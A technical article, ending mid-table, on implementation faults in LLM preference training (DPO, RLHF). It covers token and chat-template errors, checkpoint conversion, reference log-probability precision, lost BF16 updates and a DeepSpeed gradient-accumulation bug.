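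The best evidence from preference training concerns a missing BOS token. In *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*, ZhaofengWu asked the developers of RLHFlow, an open-source RLHF project, why the template of their Llama 3 model didn't add one. They replied that Meta had corrected its tokenizer only after their project, so they had trained without the token and also removed it when running their reward model. They said the effect on the reward model's accuracy was less than 1%, but didn't describe the test. This small effect is compatible with the infinite gradient norm in the base model, because RLHFlow's model had already learned to do without the token during SFT, whereas the base model had presumably seen one at the start of its training texts.

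A missing BOS token also changes the output of Gemma, Google's family of open models. In *Fixing All Gemma Bugs*, Daniel and Michael (2024) prompted the model with the opening of a knock-knock joke. It gave the expected reply, "Gemma who?", with the BOS token but repeated "Knock knock." without it.

Both faults keep coming back. irvingjr found doubled tokens in code that prepares training data (*duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*). A later change to llama.cpp, another program for running models, fixed a case where it took its BOS setting from the wrong place and so failed to remove a duplicate (*fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos*). The 2026 release notes for Unsloth's *v0.1.36 beta* list a fix that turns on the BOS token in converted copies of Gemma 4.

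### The boundary between prompt and answer

Tokenizers merge neighbouring characters into longer pieces, so a single token can contain the end of the prompt and the start of the answer. Suppose a prompt ends with an equals sign, the preferred answer is "-3" and the rejected answer is "3". The equals sign and the minus sign are separate tokens if the program tokenizes the prompt and the preferred answer separately, but they can merge into one token, "=-", if it tokenizes them together. A program that counts the tokens in the prompt alone and masks that many will then mask the minus sign too. Only the 3 is left in each answer, so DPO never trains on the minus sign that makes the preferred answer correct.

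In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) counted merges of this kind in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reference solutions contain marks showing where a calculator inserts a result, and each mark is a boundary between two pieces of text. With both the Llama and the Qwen vocabulary, tokenizing the pieces together changed the tokens at 19 of 8,564 boundaries, and each time an equals sign had merged with a minus sign or a decimal point.

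Chat templates mostly prevent such merges by putting special tokens between the prompt and the answer, but plain-text formats lack this protection. *Tokenizer causes TRL completion data collator failure* describes a program that found the start of each answer by searching for the tokens of a text label. When the user put a colon after the label, the label's last one or two tokens changed and the program could no longer find it. The program reported an error, whereas one that masks by counting tokens would continue with the wrong mask.

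### End tokens and the Phi-4 fixes

Using the EOS token as padding can also affect DPO. If the program masks the real EOS token along with the padding, the answer's log-probability leaves out the term for stopping, so the preference pair doesn't directly train the policy to stop there.

Microsoft released Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, with settings that made this mistake easy to make. Daniel and Michael (2025), in *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes*, found that Phi-4's tokenizer used the end-of-text token as BOS, EOS and padding, although the model's chat messages end with a separate end-of-message token. The chat template also opened a new assistant turn even if the calling program had not requested one, so a program that added its own opening would produce two.

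In the discussion *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, Microsoft said it was running extra tests to make sure Phi-4 lost no capability, and it then adopted the changes. A user complained in *Request to fix bugs quicker next time* that this took almost a month, and that by then many people had a faulty copy they would probably never update. Two researchers who both report starting from Phi-4 may therefore have started from different files.

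Microsoft's decision confirms that the original settings needed changing, but it doesn't show how much they had hurt performance. Daniel and Michael cite leaderboard scores in which their version matched or beat Microsoft's, but their version also had its weights rearranged, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the token fixes. Their other evidence is reports from Reddit users.

As a side effect, the correction left the end-of-message token as the only one that stops generation. According to a 2026 pull request on Microsoft's page for the model, after the sentence "The capital of France is Paris.", the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.72 and the end-of-message token 0.27. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it picks end-of-text, which doesn't stop generation, and the model continues with unrelated text until it reaches the length limit. Listing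 both tokens as stop tokens solved the problem. Without that fix, a judge or reward model may give a correct answer a low score because of the unrelated text that follows it.

### Templates that change between training and testing

Small differences in a template can change a model's answer. In the Gemma joke example, leaving out one newline after the marker that opens the model's turn made the model reply "Sure, here is the complete response:". If a preference-trained model learns one template and a benchmark program applies another, the benchmark partly measures how well the model handles an unfamiliar format.

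A chat template can render the same message differently depending on what follows it. Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning block before an assistant message that calls a tool if that message is the last in the conversation, but omits the block once the tool's result follows. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) reports that adding a tool result left the earlier tokens unchanged in 18 of the 19 model families checked. Qwen3 was the exception, and changing one line of its template fixed the problem.

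For training, TRL replaces many models' chat templates with patched versions, which Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* lists. The patches keep earlier messages stable and mark which tokens belong to the assistant. The template used in training may therefore differ from the one that comes with the model, so a paper that gives only the model's name leaves the reader to guess which template the researchers used.

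### Text that changes between sampler and trainer

In reinforcement learning, tokens can also change when the sampler passes its answers to the trainer, because several token sequences can spell the same text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model generating "HAVING" as H and AVING. If the sampler sends only the text, the trainer's tokenizer may split it into HAV and ING. The trainer then updates the probabilities of tokens that the policy did not sample, though the text and its reward are unchanged.

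The importance ratio may not reveal the error. If the trainer computes both the old and new log-probabilities on the re-tokenized text, the ratio starts at exactly 1, as it should, and the training logs look normal.

Dong and Qin measured how sensitive training is to changes in tokenization. They studied reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so their results are only indirect evidence about preference training. With a small Qwen model that was learning three-digit addition, they computed an update from a batch of answers, then split some of the tokens into two pieces that spell the same text and computed the update again. They measured the distance between the two updates, relative to their length, and compared it with the distance between updates from two different batches. Splitting one random token in each answer, or about one token in 25, moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing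 the whole batch. The ratio was 0.715 when they split the earliest possible token, 0.433 when they split the latest, and 0.945 when they split a third of all tokens.

These shifts also pointed partly in the same direction across batches, so they might add up over many updates instead of cancelling. Dong and Qin compared only batches that started from the same checkpoint, and the shared direction could change during training.

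Real programs alter far fewer tokens than that. Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 answers from each of four models in each of three settings, converted them to text and tokenized them again. With the smallest model on GSM8K, 5.2% of answers changed with the chat template and 4.1% without it. In every other setting, at most 0.39% of answers changed. Affected answers differed in 2.6 tokens on average, and at most 0.08% of all tokens changed in any setting.

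One study tested whether re-tokenization affects the final model by training 18 pairs of models on a fixed set of GSM8K answers. One model in each pair trained on the original tokens and the other on a version with 10% of the tokens split, which is more than a hundred times the highest rate the study found in practice. The model trained on the original tokens scored higher in 14 pairs. Its average lead across all 18 was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−1.2 to 3.8). In a control experiment that changed only the order of the data, the differences between paired runs had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Re-tokenization at realistic rates in single-turn training therefore probably has too small an effect to detect in one benchmark score.

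If re-tokenization does matter, reweighting the update is unlikely to repair it. Dong and Qin proved this for a simple model that can write only the strings aa, ab, ba and bb. Suppose it has just sampled ab. If each string is a single token, an update of size λ lowers the score of every other string s by λ · π(s), where π(s) is the string's probability. The balance between ba and bb therefore shifts:

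change in log( π(ba) / π(bb) ) = λ · ( π(bb) − π(ba) )

With π(ba) = 0.3, π(bb) = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the change is −0.1, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.7. If each letter is a token instead, the model picks the second letter from a separate table of scores for each first letter. Training on ab changes the table for first letters and the table used after a, but not the table used after b, so the ratio stays at 3 however the tokens are weighted. Unless ba and bb are equally likely, the two versions agree only if neither is updated. A language model shares its weights across all contexts, so the proof doesn't carry over directly, but it shows why correcting with importance ratios isn't reliable here.

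The risk is greater for agents, which call tools over many turns. A program may turn the model's tool call into structured data, then write it back out as text for the next prompt. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) shows an example in which the model wrote a call without spaces and the rewritten call had a space after every comma and colon. Some templates also delete the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. In both cases the text itself changes, so every later token has a different context from the one in which the policy chose it.

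The remedy is to keep the sampled token IDs instead of reconstructing them from text. vLLM can now return these IDs with each answer. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system whose server stores the tokens and log-probabilities of each turn and overrides any token data that the agent program supplies. PPO-based RLHF needs this precaution if its sampler and trainer exchange text, but DPO on a fixed dataset of texts doesn't, since it has no sampled tokens to preserve.

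### Converting a checkpoint

A model often passes through several file formats in one project. Researchers may download it in Hugging Face's format, convert it for training with Megatron (NVIDIA's library for splitting large models across many GPUs), and convert it back for evaluation. A converter renames the weights and often has to rearrange them. Not all mistakes cause an error message. For example, if a converter doesn't transpose a square matrix when it should, the matrix still loads because its shape is the same either way.

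Even a perfect conversion can change later training. Phi-4 stores each attention layer's query, key and value matrices as one merged matrix. Unsloth's version separates them, as Llama does. Both versions compute the same outputs but train differently under low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and trains a small correction to it. The correction is the product B · A of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension, the rank, limits how complex it can be. With the merged matrix and a rank of 16, the query, key and value parts share one A. After the split, each has its own, so the combined correction can reach a rank of 48. Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth say the split makes fine-tuning more accurate, but they report no test of the split alone.

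Many small models use one matrix both to convert input tokens to vectors and to score the next token, an arrangement called tied embeddings. The checkpoint file then needs only one copy of the matrix, and if the new program is set up to load two, it may fill the missing output matrix with random numbers. In the reverse error, training has changed the two copies separately but the configuration still describes them as tied, so the program uses the input matrix for both jobs and discards the trained output matrix.

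Converting a checkpoint can enlarge its vocabulary because GPUs work faster with certain sizes. Microsoft padded Phi-4's vocabulary to a multiple of 64 with unused tokens, and TRL does the same by default when it copies a chat template from one model to another. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would get 47 extra entries. Suppose each extra entry has a logit of 0, which adds e^0 = 1 to the softmax denominator, and the real tokens add 1,000. A program that includes the extra entries divides by 1,047 instead of 1,000, which lowers every log-probability by 0.046, or 4.6 in total over a 100-token answer. In DPO, most of this difference cancels if the same program computes the log-probabilities for both the policy and the reference model, but not if stored reference values came from a different program.

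Conversion can also get a model's position settings wrong. Most current models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that grows with the position. A constant called the base sets how fast each pair rotates. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, while older models commonly used 10,000. A converter that used the older value for Llama 3 would make a pair in the middle of the range rotate about seven times too fast. The extra scaling settings for long texts can also be wrong. *Mirror llama4 rope scaling fixes, small model simplify*, a change to Meta's Llama Stack software, corrected them for Llama 4. When that model came out, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle acknowledged reports of uneven quality across services and said he expected the public implementations to need several days to get everything right (quoted in Willison 2025, *Initial impressions of Llama 4*).

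Number formats can also corrupt token positions. Daniel and Michael found that the version of Gemma for Keras, a neural network library, stored positions in BF16. Between 4,096 and 8,192, BF16 can represent only every 32nd whole number, so positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192. Gemma also adds 1 to the weights that scale each layer's values. In BF16, 1 + 0.003 rounds to 1, so this addition has to happen in FP32.

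However, a more precise conversion can be less faithful to the original model. Gemma multiplies its token embeddings by the square root of 3,072, about 55.43, but Google's code rounds this to 55.5 in BF16. If Google also trained the model that way, a converted version that uses the exact root would be slightly wrong. Daniel and Michael judged their Gemma fixes by comparing loss curves and numerical errors with Google's implementation, but they didn't publish benchmark scores from before and after the fixes. Hugging Face adopted some of the fixes in its Transformers library.

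Conversion may also round the weights. NVIDIA's *Llama, Mistral and other Llama-like model support in Megatron-LM* recommends BF16 when converting a checkpoint for training. If the source is an FP32 checkpoint, rounding discards any change from earlier preference training that is too small to reach the next BF16 value. Converting from BF16 to FP16 is exact for most weights, because FP16 has finer steps, but it can turn extremely small weights into zero.

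### Merging adapters into quantized weights

To save memory, many people train LoRA adapters on a quantized model, which stores each weight in very few bits, often four. The adapter stays in a higher-precision format. After training, they usually merge the two into a single set of weights, and there are several ways to do this.

Take a simplified case in which the quantized format can store only multiples of 0.01. An original weight of 0.0137 becomes 0.01, and the adapter learns to add 0.002, so the model that went through training had an effective weight of 0.012. The merged weight depends on the method:

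| Method of merging | Resulting weight |
|---|---|
| Add the adapter to the quantized value and save in 16 bits | about 0.012 |
| Add the adapter to the original 16-bit weight | about 0.0157 |
| Add the adapter, then quantize again | 0.01 |

Only the first method preserves the model that the researchers trained. The second restores the original weight's precision, which may help or hurt, since the adapter learned to work with the rounded weight. In the third, the adapter's change to this weight disappears, much like the lost BF16 updates described earlier. Preference training may be especially prone to this loss because it typically uses low learning rates, which produce small changes. Published scores from before and after merging are hard to find for preference-trained models, and warnings about merging are still based mostly on calculations and anecdotes.

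### A before-and-after test

One can find most of these faults by running the same texts through the old and new software and comparing first the token IDs, then the log-probability of each token. Different token IDs point to the tokenizer, the template or the special tokens. If the IDs match but the log-probabilities don't, the cause is in the weights, the model's configuration or the arithmetic.

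The checkpoint converter in OLMo Core, the training library for the open OLMo models, has a built-in test that compares the converted model's outputs with the original's. As *Source code for olmo_core.nn.hf.convert_checkpoint* shows, the program feeds 60 random tokens to both models and requires their next-token scores to agree to within about 0.0001, ignoring any padded vocabulary entries. This would catch a misplaced weight matrix or a wrong base value for the position encoding.

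But such a test uses random token IDs, so it doesn't check the tokenizer or chat template. If the user asks for a new number format, the program also converts the original model to that format before comparing the two, so the test doesn't measure the rounding error. Sixty tokens are also too few to expose the Keras fault in Gemma, because BF16 represents whole numbers exactly up to 256. A fuller test would use real conversations with and without a system message, include some very long texts, and compare the converted model with the original in its original format.

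Separate programs rarely agree exactly, so the test needs a tolerance. In *Add New Models*, NVIDIA requires every new model in its reinforcement learning library, NeMo RL, to pass checks that the trainer and the sampler assign similar log-probabilities. NVIDIA also gives a formula for the disagreement over n tokens:

error = (1/n) · Σ exp( | log-probability in trainer − log-probability in sampler | )

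Perfect agreement gives 1, and NVIDIA typically accepts values below 1.03 to 1.05. But an average can hide a serious local fault. If 999 tokens agree perfectly and the log-probability of one differs by 3, the error is only 1.019. That token might be the EOS token, so it helps to check the largest differences as well as the average.

Rerunning the comparison in FP32 helps separate rounding errors from real mistakes. In *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user found that the gap between the two programs almost vanished in FP32. A gap caused by a wrong position setting or a missing matrix would remain.

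For agents, comparing tokens exactly can raise false alarms, because re-tokenized text may differ harmlessly from the sampled tokens. LMSYS therefore compares a stored conversation with a freshly rendered one by requiring the special tokens at message boundaries to match exactly and the text between them to be the same, though its tokens may differ. It logs differences in the model's own messages, since models don't always follow the template's format. It treats any other difference as a bug and blocks the software change that caused it.

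The test would still miss two of the EOS problems. Masking the EOS token changes neither the token IDs nor the log-probabilities, so the test should also print which tokens count towards the loss. Phi-4's missing stop token is a generation setting and doesn't affect how fixed text is scored, so catching it requires generating some answers and counting how many end before the length limit.

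## Precision and reference log-probabilities in DPO

The DPO loss subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities from the policy's. The formula assumes that both come from the same calculation with different weights, but a program may run the two models at different times, in different number formats or with different kernels. Any resulting difference enters the loss as if the policy had learned it.

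The code for the DPO loss varies little between programs. For example, PyTorch's developers based the DPO loss in torchtune, their fine-tuning library, on TRL's. Programs differ more in how they obtain the reference log-probabilities.

### Live, stored and adapter-off references

A DPO implementation can run the reference model alongside the policy during training, or compute and store its log-probabilities beforehand. *Tulu 3* stored them when training a 70-billion-parameter model. It also ran the preferred and rejected answers in separate forward passes instead of the usual single batch. The paper presents both changes as ways to save memory.

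*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that storing the reference log-probabilities fixes the reference model for the whole run, which rules out some variants of DPO. For example, one option in TRL replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% current policy and 40% previous reference, and users can't combine it with stored log-probabilities.

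Storing the reference log-probabilities also means calculating them separately from the policy's. To save time, TRL lets the user choose a larger batch size for this calculation than for training. A GPU library may use a different kernel for a different batch size, and the sums then round differently, so batch size can affect the results even though it isn't in the DPO formula.

LoRA allows a live reference without a second copy of the model. Because the original weights stay frozen, the program can switch the adapter off to run the starting model, then switch it back on. This works only if the adapter was new when DPO began. If DPO continues training an adapter from SFT, switching it off gives the model as it was before SFT, which is the wrong reference.

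An older version of Hugging Face's TRL manual lists three ways to avoid this. The user can load two complete models, which takes a lot of memory; merge the SFT adapter into the base model and train a new adapter on top; or load the SFT adapter twice under different names, train one copy and keep the other as the reference. Merging causes trouble if the base model is quantized. The manual recommends converting the base to a higher precision before merging, but the user must then either quantize the merged model again, which rounds its weights a second time, or accept the larger memory use.

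A quantized reference isn't necessarily a problem. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes using DPO to train adapters on two 14-billion-parameter models quantized to 4 bits. If the reference is the same 4-bit model with its adapter off, the policy and the reference start with the same quantization error. Stored reference log-probabilities from the original 16-bit model would not include that error, so the policy and the reference would differ before training began.

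*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model with 4-bit quantization and LoRA, using precomputed log-probabilities from several reference models. Training was numerically unstable, and neither lower learning rates nor gradient clipping fixed this in small trials. The precomputed log-probabilities are one possible cause. Another is the main learning rate of 0.0001, which was ten times what Hugging Face suggests for DPO with adapters.

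### From a per-token error to the loss

Suppose the policy and the reference are the same model, but the reference's log-probabilities are off by about 0.01 per token. Errors of this size occur between separate programs. *Relax* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement learning system, reports an average gap per token between trainer and sampler of 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16 for a 4-billion-parameter model. Two forward passes in one program would probably agree more closely.

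If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel within an answer. Over 400 tokens they add up to about √400 × 0.01 = 0.2. The loss compares two answers, so the combined error is about √2 × 0.2 = 0.28. An error that is the same for every token adds up in full, to 4 over 400 tokens, but cancels if the other answer has the same length. If one answer is 200 tokens longer, an error of 2 remains. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives the change inside σ:

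| Error in the reference | Tokens in preferred / rejected answer | Error before β | Error after β | Loss (correct value 0.693) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, about 0.01 per token | 400 / 400 | about ±0.28 | about ±0.028 | 0.679 or 0.707 |
| Every token 0.01 too low | 400 / 400 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Every token 0.01 too low | 600 / 400 | +2 | +0.2 | 0.598 |
| Every token 0.01 too low | 400 / 600 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.798 |

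The constant error also changes how much each pair contributes to training. A pair's gradient is proportional to σ(−z), where z is the value inside σ in the loss. This weight should be 0.5 at the start. In the third row it is 0.45, because the policy appears to favour the preferred answer already, and in the fourth it is 0.55. Pairs in which people preferred the longer answer therefore count 10% too little, and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one count 10% too much, so the policy drifts toward short answers. If the reference values were too high instead, it would drift toward long ones.

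Lowering β reduces this error's contribution to the loss but not its effect on a fully trained policy. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so any error in log π_ref carries over directly to the policy's log-probability. With the error above, the probability of the longer answer relative to the shorter one would end up e^(−2), or about 0.14, times what it should be. Real DPO runs usually stop long before that point.

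Long answers and a high β make the loss more sensitive to errors in the log-probabilities. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO with β = 0.5 and summed log-probabilities on sequences of up to 64,000 tokens. If one answer were 10,000 tokens longer than the other, a constant error of 0.0001 per token would shift the value inside σ by 0.5 and change the starting loss to 0.474 or 0.974.

Other projects divide each answer's log-probability ratio by its length. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses this version with β = 5. A constant error per token then cancels even when the two answers differ in length. The random errors in the first row of the table would shift the value inside σ by about 0.0035, an eighth of the shift in standard DPO. Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* documents a program that uses this version by default, and NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* documents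 one that needs a single setting to use it. Reference errors may therefore affect two papers very differently, even if both report using DPO.

The format in which a program saves or subtracts the summed log-probabilities matters too. A 400-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a total of −400. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring BF16 values are 2 apart, so rounding can change the total by up to 1, or 0.1 after multiplying by β = 0.1. In FP32 the gap is about 0.00003. Reward-model loss also compares two numbers, and OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* explains that users can compute it in FP32 if BF16 proves unstable.

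Rounding errors in stored values can be one-sided. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* describes an online reinforcement learning program that stored intermediate outputs in BF16 and later computed log-probabilities from them in FP32. The average importance ratio at the first step was consistently below 1, and all the clipping happened on the low side. DPO is less fragile than online methods in this respect because it has no clipping, but a one-sided error in its reference log-probabilities would still add up over the tokens of an answer.

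### When the error cancels

The DPO loss subtracts the reference's log-probabilities from the policy's, so an error that affects both equally cancels. At the first step, if both models have the same weights and run through the same deterministic code, every error cancels. As training changes the policy's weights, its rounding errors also change, and the cancellation is no longer exact.

An error that cancels between the policy and reference log-probabilities can still harm the trained model. If both calculations omit the EOS token, the loss starts at the right value, but DPO doesn't train the policy to stop. If both use the wrong position setting, training improves a version of the model damaged by that setting.

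Dropout noise doesn't cancel between the policy and reference log-probabilities, because it differs from one forward pass to the next. Both are noisy when the reference model runs during training with dropout on, but only the policy's are noisy when the reference values were computed in evaluation mode and stored. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for the open-source training system AReaL, includes an example that disables dropout and labels this as required for stability.

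Adapters can have their own dropout, and *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* reports a rate of 0.05. In standard LoRA, one of the adapter's two matrices starts at zero, so the adapter initially adds nothing and its dropout introduces noise only as training proceeds. A program's general setting for disabling dropout may also apply to the adapter, in which case a paper could report a dropout rate that the run never used.

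### The first loss should be ln 2

A DPO run whose reference is its own starting model should begin with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. This holds for every pair and any β, and also for the length-normalized loss. It wouldn't hold with the mistake described above, where switching off an SFT adapter makes the pre-SFT model the reference.

The average loss can look right even when the losses for individual pairs are wrong, so it is important to check individual pairs. Suppose the constant error is again 0.01, and the preferred answer has 600 tokens and the rejected one 400 in half of the pairs, with the lengths reversed in the other half. The losses are then 0.598 and 0.798, and few people would question their average of 0.698. The random errors in the example would raise the average by only about 0.0001. The largest difference between the policy's and the reference's log-probability for any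 one answer is a much better measure than the average loss.

TRL's default logging makes the check harder because it averages the loss over every 10 steps and doesn't log the first step separately. The first number a user sees therefore includes losses computed after as many as nine updates. Logging every step shows the first step's loss on its own.

The first loss also differs from ln 2 when the reference is deliberately not the starting policy, or when the loss includes extra terms, such as an SFT loss on the preferred answer. To check the setup in these cases, one can temporarily use the starting policy as the reference, remove the extra terms and confirm that the first loss is ln 2.

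### Packing and fused losses

Packing joins all the sequences in a batch into one long row, which avoids wasting computation on padding. The program must then prevent each sequence from attending to its neighbours and restart the position count at every boundary. TRL supports this only with versions 2 and 3 of FlashAttention, a fused attention kernel that can handle such rows.

If the separation between examples in a packed row failed, an answer's log-probability would depend on any examples before it. The first loss would still be exactly ln 2 with a live reference that receives the same rows, but not with reference log-probabilities stored from padded batches or from rows packed in another order. A more thorough check compares an answer's log-probability when the answer is processed alone with its log-probability in a packed row.

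Fused loss kernels save memory at the network's output layer. Computing log-probabilities ordinarily requires storing a score for every vocabulary entry at every position. With TRL's default batch of 8 pairs, up to 1,024 tokens per sequence and a vocabulary of about 128,000, these scores take up to about 8.4 gigabytes in FP32, and a reference model run during training needs its own set. Liger combines the final matrix multiplication with the loss and processes the positions in chunks, so it never stores all the scores at once. *Liger Kernel* reports that its kernels for DPO and related methods use up to 80% less memory.

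A fused kernel such as Liger's replaces the code that applies the mask, adds up the log-probabilities and averages the loss, so it has to do each of these the same way as the ordinary version. A Red Hat issue report describes a case where the company's training library summed the loss across machines before dividing, but Liger calculated it differently. The suggested workaround was to turn Liger off. The report concerns general model training and gives no benchmark scores. There seems to be no public comparison of finished DPO models trained with and without Liger.

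### Lost updates at DPO learning rates

Correct reference values don't help if rounding erases the policy's updates. If the weights are stored in BF16 without an FP32 copy, every update smaller than 1/512 of the weight is lost. An Adam step is typically about the size of the learning rate, and at most 7.3 times the learning rate.

The table shows the largest weight that could still change at each learning rate if the weights were stored in BF16 without an FP32 copy. These projects may have trained with such a copy.

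| | Learning rate | Largest weight a typical step could change | Largest weight any step could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 32B Think | 0.00000007 | 0.00004 | 0.0003 |
| Typical DPO run | 0.0000005 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 0.0000009 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B Instruct | 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |

The closest thing to a controlled test of how weight precision affects DPO comes from Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on about 61,000 preference pairs at many learning rates. One version stored the weights in FP32 and the other in BF16 with no FP32 copy, but both did most of their arithmetic in BF16. When all 16 layers were trainable, training loss was lowest at a learning rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the FP32 version and about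 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the BF16 version, which is 32 times higher. In SFT with a closely related model, the best rates differed by a factor of less than 6.

Chen and colleagues found that the share of weights whose updates are not lost to rounding grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate. Doubling the rate therefore roughly quadruples the progress per step in BF16, but only doubles it in FP32. If the two DPO runs made about equal progress per step at their best rates, rounding must have cancelled about 97% of the progress the BF16 run would have made at its higher rate without rounding.

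Chen and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls in proportion to the number of trainable layers in FP32, but only with its square root in BF16. Two further experiments suggest that rounding the weights causes this difference. DPO still followed the square-root pattern when only the weights were in BF16 and the gradients and Adam's running averages were in FP32. In SFT, rounding each weight up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, lowered the best learning rate to the FP32 level.

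The DPO experiments have important limits. Chen and colleagues used one random seed and chose learning rates by training loss, with loss on held-out pairs as a second measure. They didn't compare the quality of the models' answers. They varied the precision of the updates but not how they obtained the reference values, which they always stored before training.

Their results do support the earlier warning against comparing formats at a single learning rate. A BF16 run would barely change the weights at the best rate for FP32, and an FP32 run would overshoot at the best rate for BF16. A similar mismatch may explain the mixed results in *PiSSA* (2024), which compared the formats in SFT on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, FP32 scored 5.2 points higher than BF16 with LLaMA-2-7B, but 7.2 points lower with Mistral-7B and 6.5 lower with LLaMA-3-8B. Variation between runs could also account for part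 of these differences.

Some libraries don't let users choose the precision of the main weights. According to a comment in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.models.policy.dtensor_policy_worker*, the program always loads the model in FP32 because keeping the main copy of the weights in lower precision has caused convergence problems. Adapters are probably less likely than full models to lose updates to rounding, because one of their matrices starts at zero, where BF16 values are very closely spaced, and because they usually train at higher learning rates.

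### The original code and TRL

A public experiment log from 2023, *TRL/Original DPO*, compares TRL with the code that Rafailov and colleagues released. The experimenter found that the original code, in FP32 and with two models in memory, worked better than TRL with LoRA and BF16, and called the difference "quite large". The log has charts from 38 runs, but its written conclusion gives no scores.

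This is weak evidence about precision, because the two setups differed in codebase, number format, number of trainable weights and probably how they ran the reference model. LoRA alone could explain the gap, particularly if its learning rate was too low. The experimenter seems to have suspected this too and planned to try other LoRA settings. Running TRL in FP32 with all weights trainable would have shown how much of the difference came from the codebase.

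In their instructions for the original DPO code, Rafailov and colleagues recommend BF16 mixed precision for a speedup of about 50% and use it in their worked example. The setting that enables it is named for the policy, and they don't specify the reference model's format. Someone who reports using "the original DPO code" has therefore not fully specified the precision of either model.

Ai2 retrained three released DPO models with a program that stores the reference log-probabilities. The new models were "roughly on par" with the old ones, and Ai2's researchers think random seeds may explain the slight differences. This is somewhat reassuring about stored values, but Ai2 had already used them for *Tulu 3*, so the comparison tests whether the recipe is repeatable more than whether stored values give the same result as values computed during training. No one seems to have published a comparison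 of two DPO runs that differ only in the reference's number format, or only in whether its values were stored.

### Comparisons with reference-free methods

Some relatives of DPO have no reference model and so can't have this kind of error. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course, gives the loss for one of them, SimPO:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

|y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. ORPO, another such method, combines an SFT loss with a comparison of the two answers' odds under the policy.

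If a codebase computes reference log-probabilities incorrectly, the error will hurt only DPO's results in a comparison with SimPO. The comparison will still look fair if both methods use the same data, model and evaluation. There is no evidence that such an error caused SimPO's narrow lead over DPO on Arena-Hard, but an error too small to notice in the loss curve could plausibly affect a gap of that size.

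A reference error that grows with answer length acts as a hidden reward or penalty for long answers. If the error makes answers longer and the judge prefers long answers, the bias could raise DPO's score instead of lowering it. SimPO would avoid this effect too, but it is as vulnerable as DPO to lost updates and faulty chat templates.

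## The DeepSpeed bug that weakened published baselines

In 2025 several research groups proposed merging supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) into a single training stage. They reported that these "mixed-policy" methods taught language models mathematics better than the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Alexis Limozin and colleagues, April 2026) found that two bugs in widely used training libraries had weakened the SFT models in those comparisons. With the bugs fixed, the usual sequence outperformed the mixed-policy methods.

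All of this training used worked solutions and checkable answers, so it is only indirect evidence about preference optimization. But DPO runs could also have had the more serious bug, because it was in DeepSpeed's gradient handling, which works the same way for any loss function.

A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on problems it never solves, and mixed-policy methods try to fix this. Limozin and colleagues compared five of them with the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. LUFFY adds expert solutions to the groups of answers used in GRPO. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with SFT on the problems the model fails. SRFT combines the SFT and reinforcement learning losses in every batch. Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it continue. HPT uses SFT on a problem if all the model's attempts fail, and GRPO otherwise.

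### What happened to eight micro-batches

LUFFY trained its SFT baseline with OpenRLHF, which runs on DeepSpeed. It used stage 2 of ZeRO, DeepSpeed's sharding scheme, which splits the optimizer state and gradients across GPUs. It also moved the Adam optimizer to the CPU to save more GPU memory. With this setup, gradient accumulation requires keeping a running sum of the gradients in CPU memory until the last micro-batch is finished.

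A May 2024 copy of DeepSpeed's *stage 1 and 2* source code shows how it used to accumulate gradients. After each micro-batch except the first, the program fetched the stored sum from the CPU and added it to the gradient it had just computed on the GPU. If more micro-batches remained, it copied the new total back to the CPU. After the last one, it sent the total to the FP32 buffer that Adam reads.

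A September 2024 change to DeepSpeed, *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, introduced the bug. Its author had noticed that the micro-batch counter started at 1 in the first update and at 0 in all later ones. The author also considered it a mistake to copy gradients before the last micro-batch, but that copying saved the running sum. After the change, DeepSpeed copied gradients to the CPU only when the counter was 0, which was after the first micro-batch.

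Suppose a GPU processes eight micro-batches with gradients g1 to g8:

| Micro-batch | Total in the correct code | Total in the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g1, stored | g1, stored |
| 2 | g1 + g2, stored | g1 + g2, not stored |
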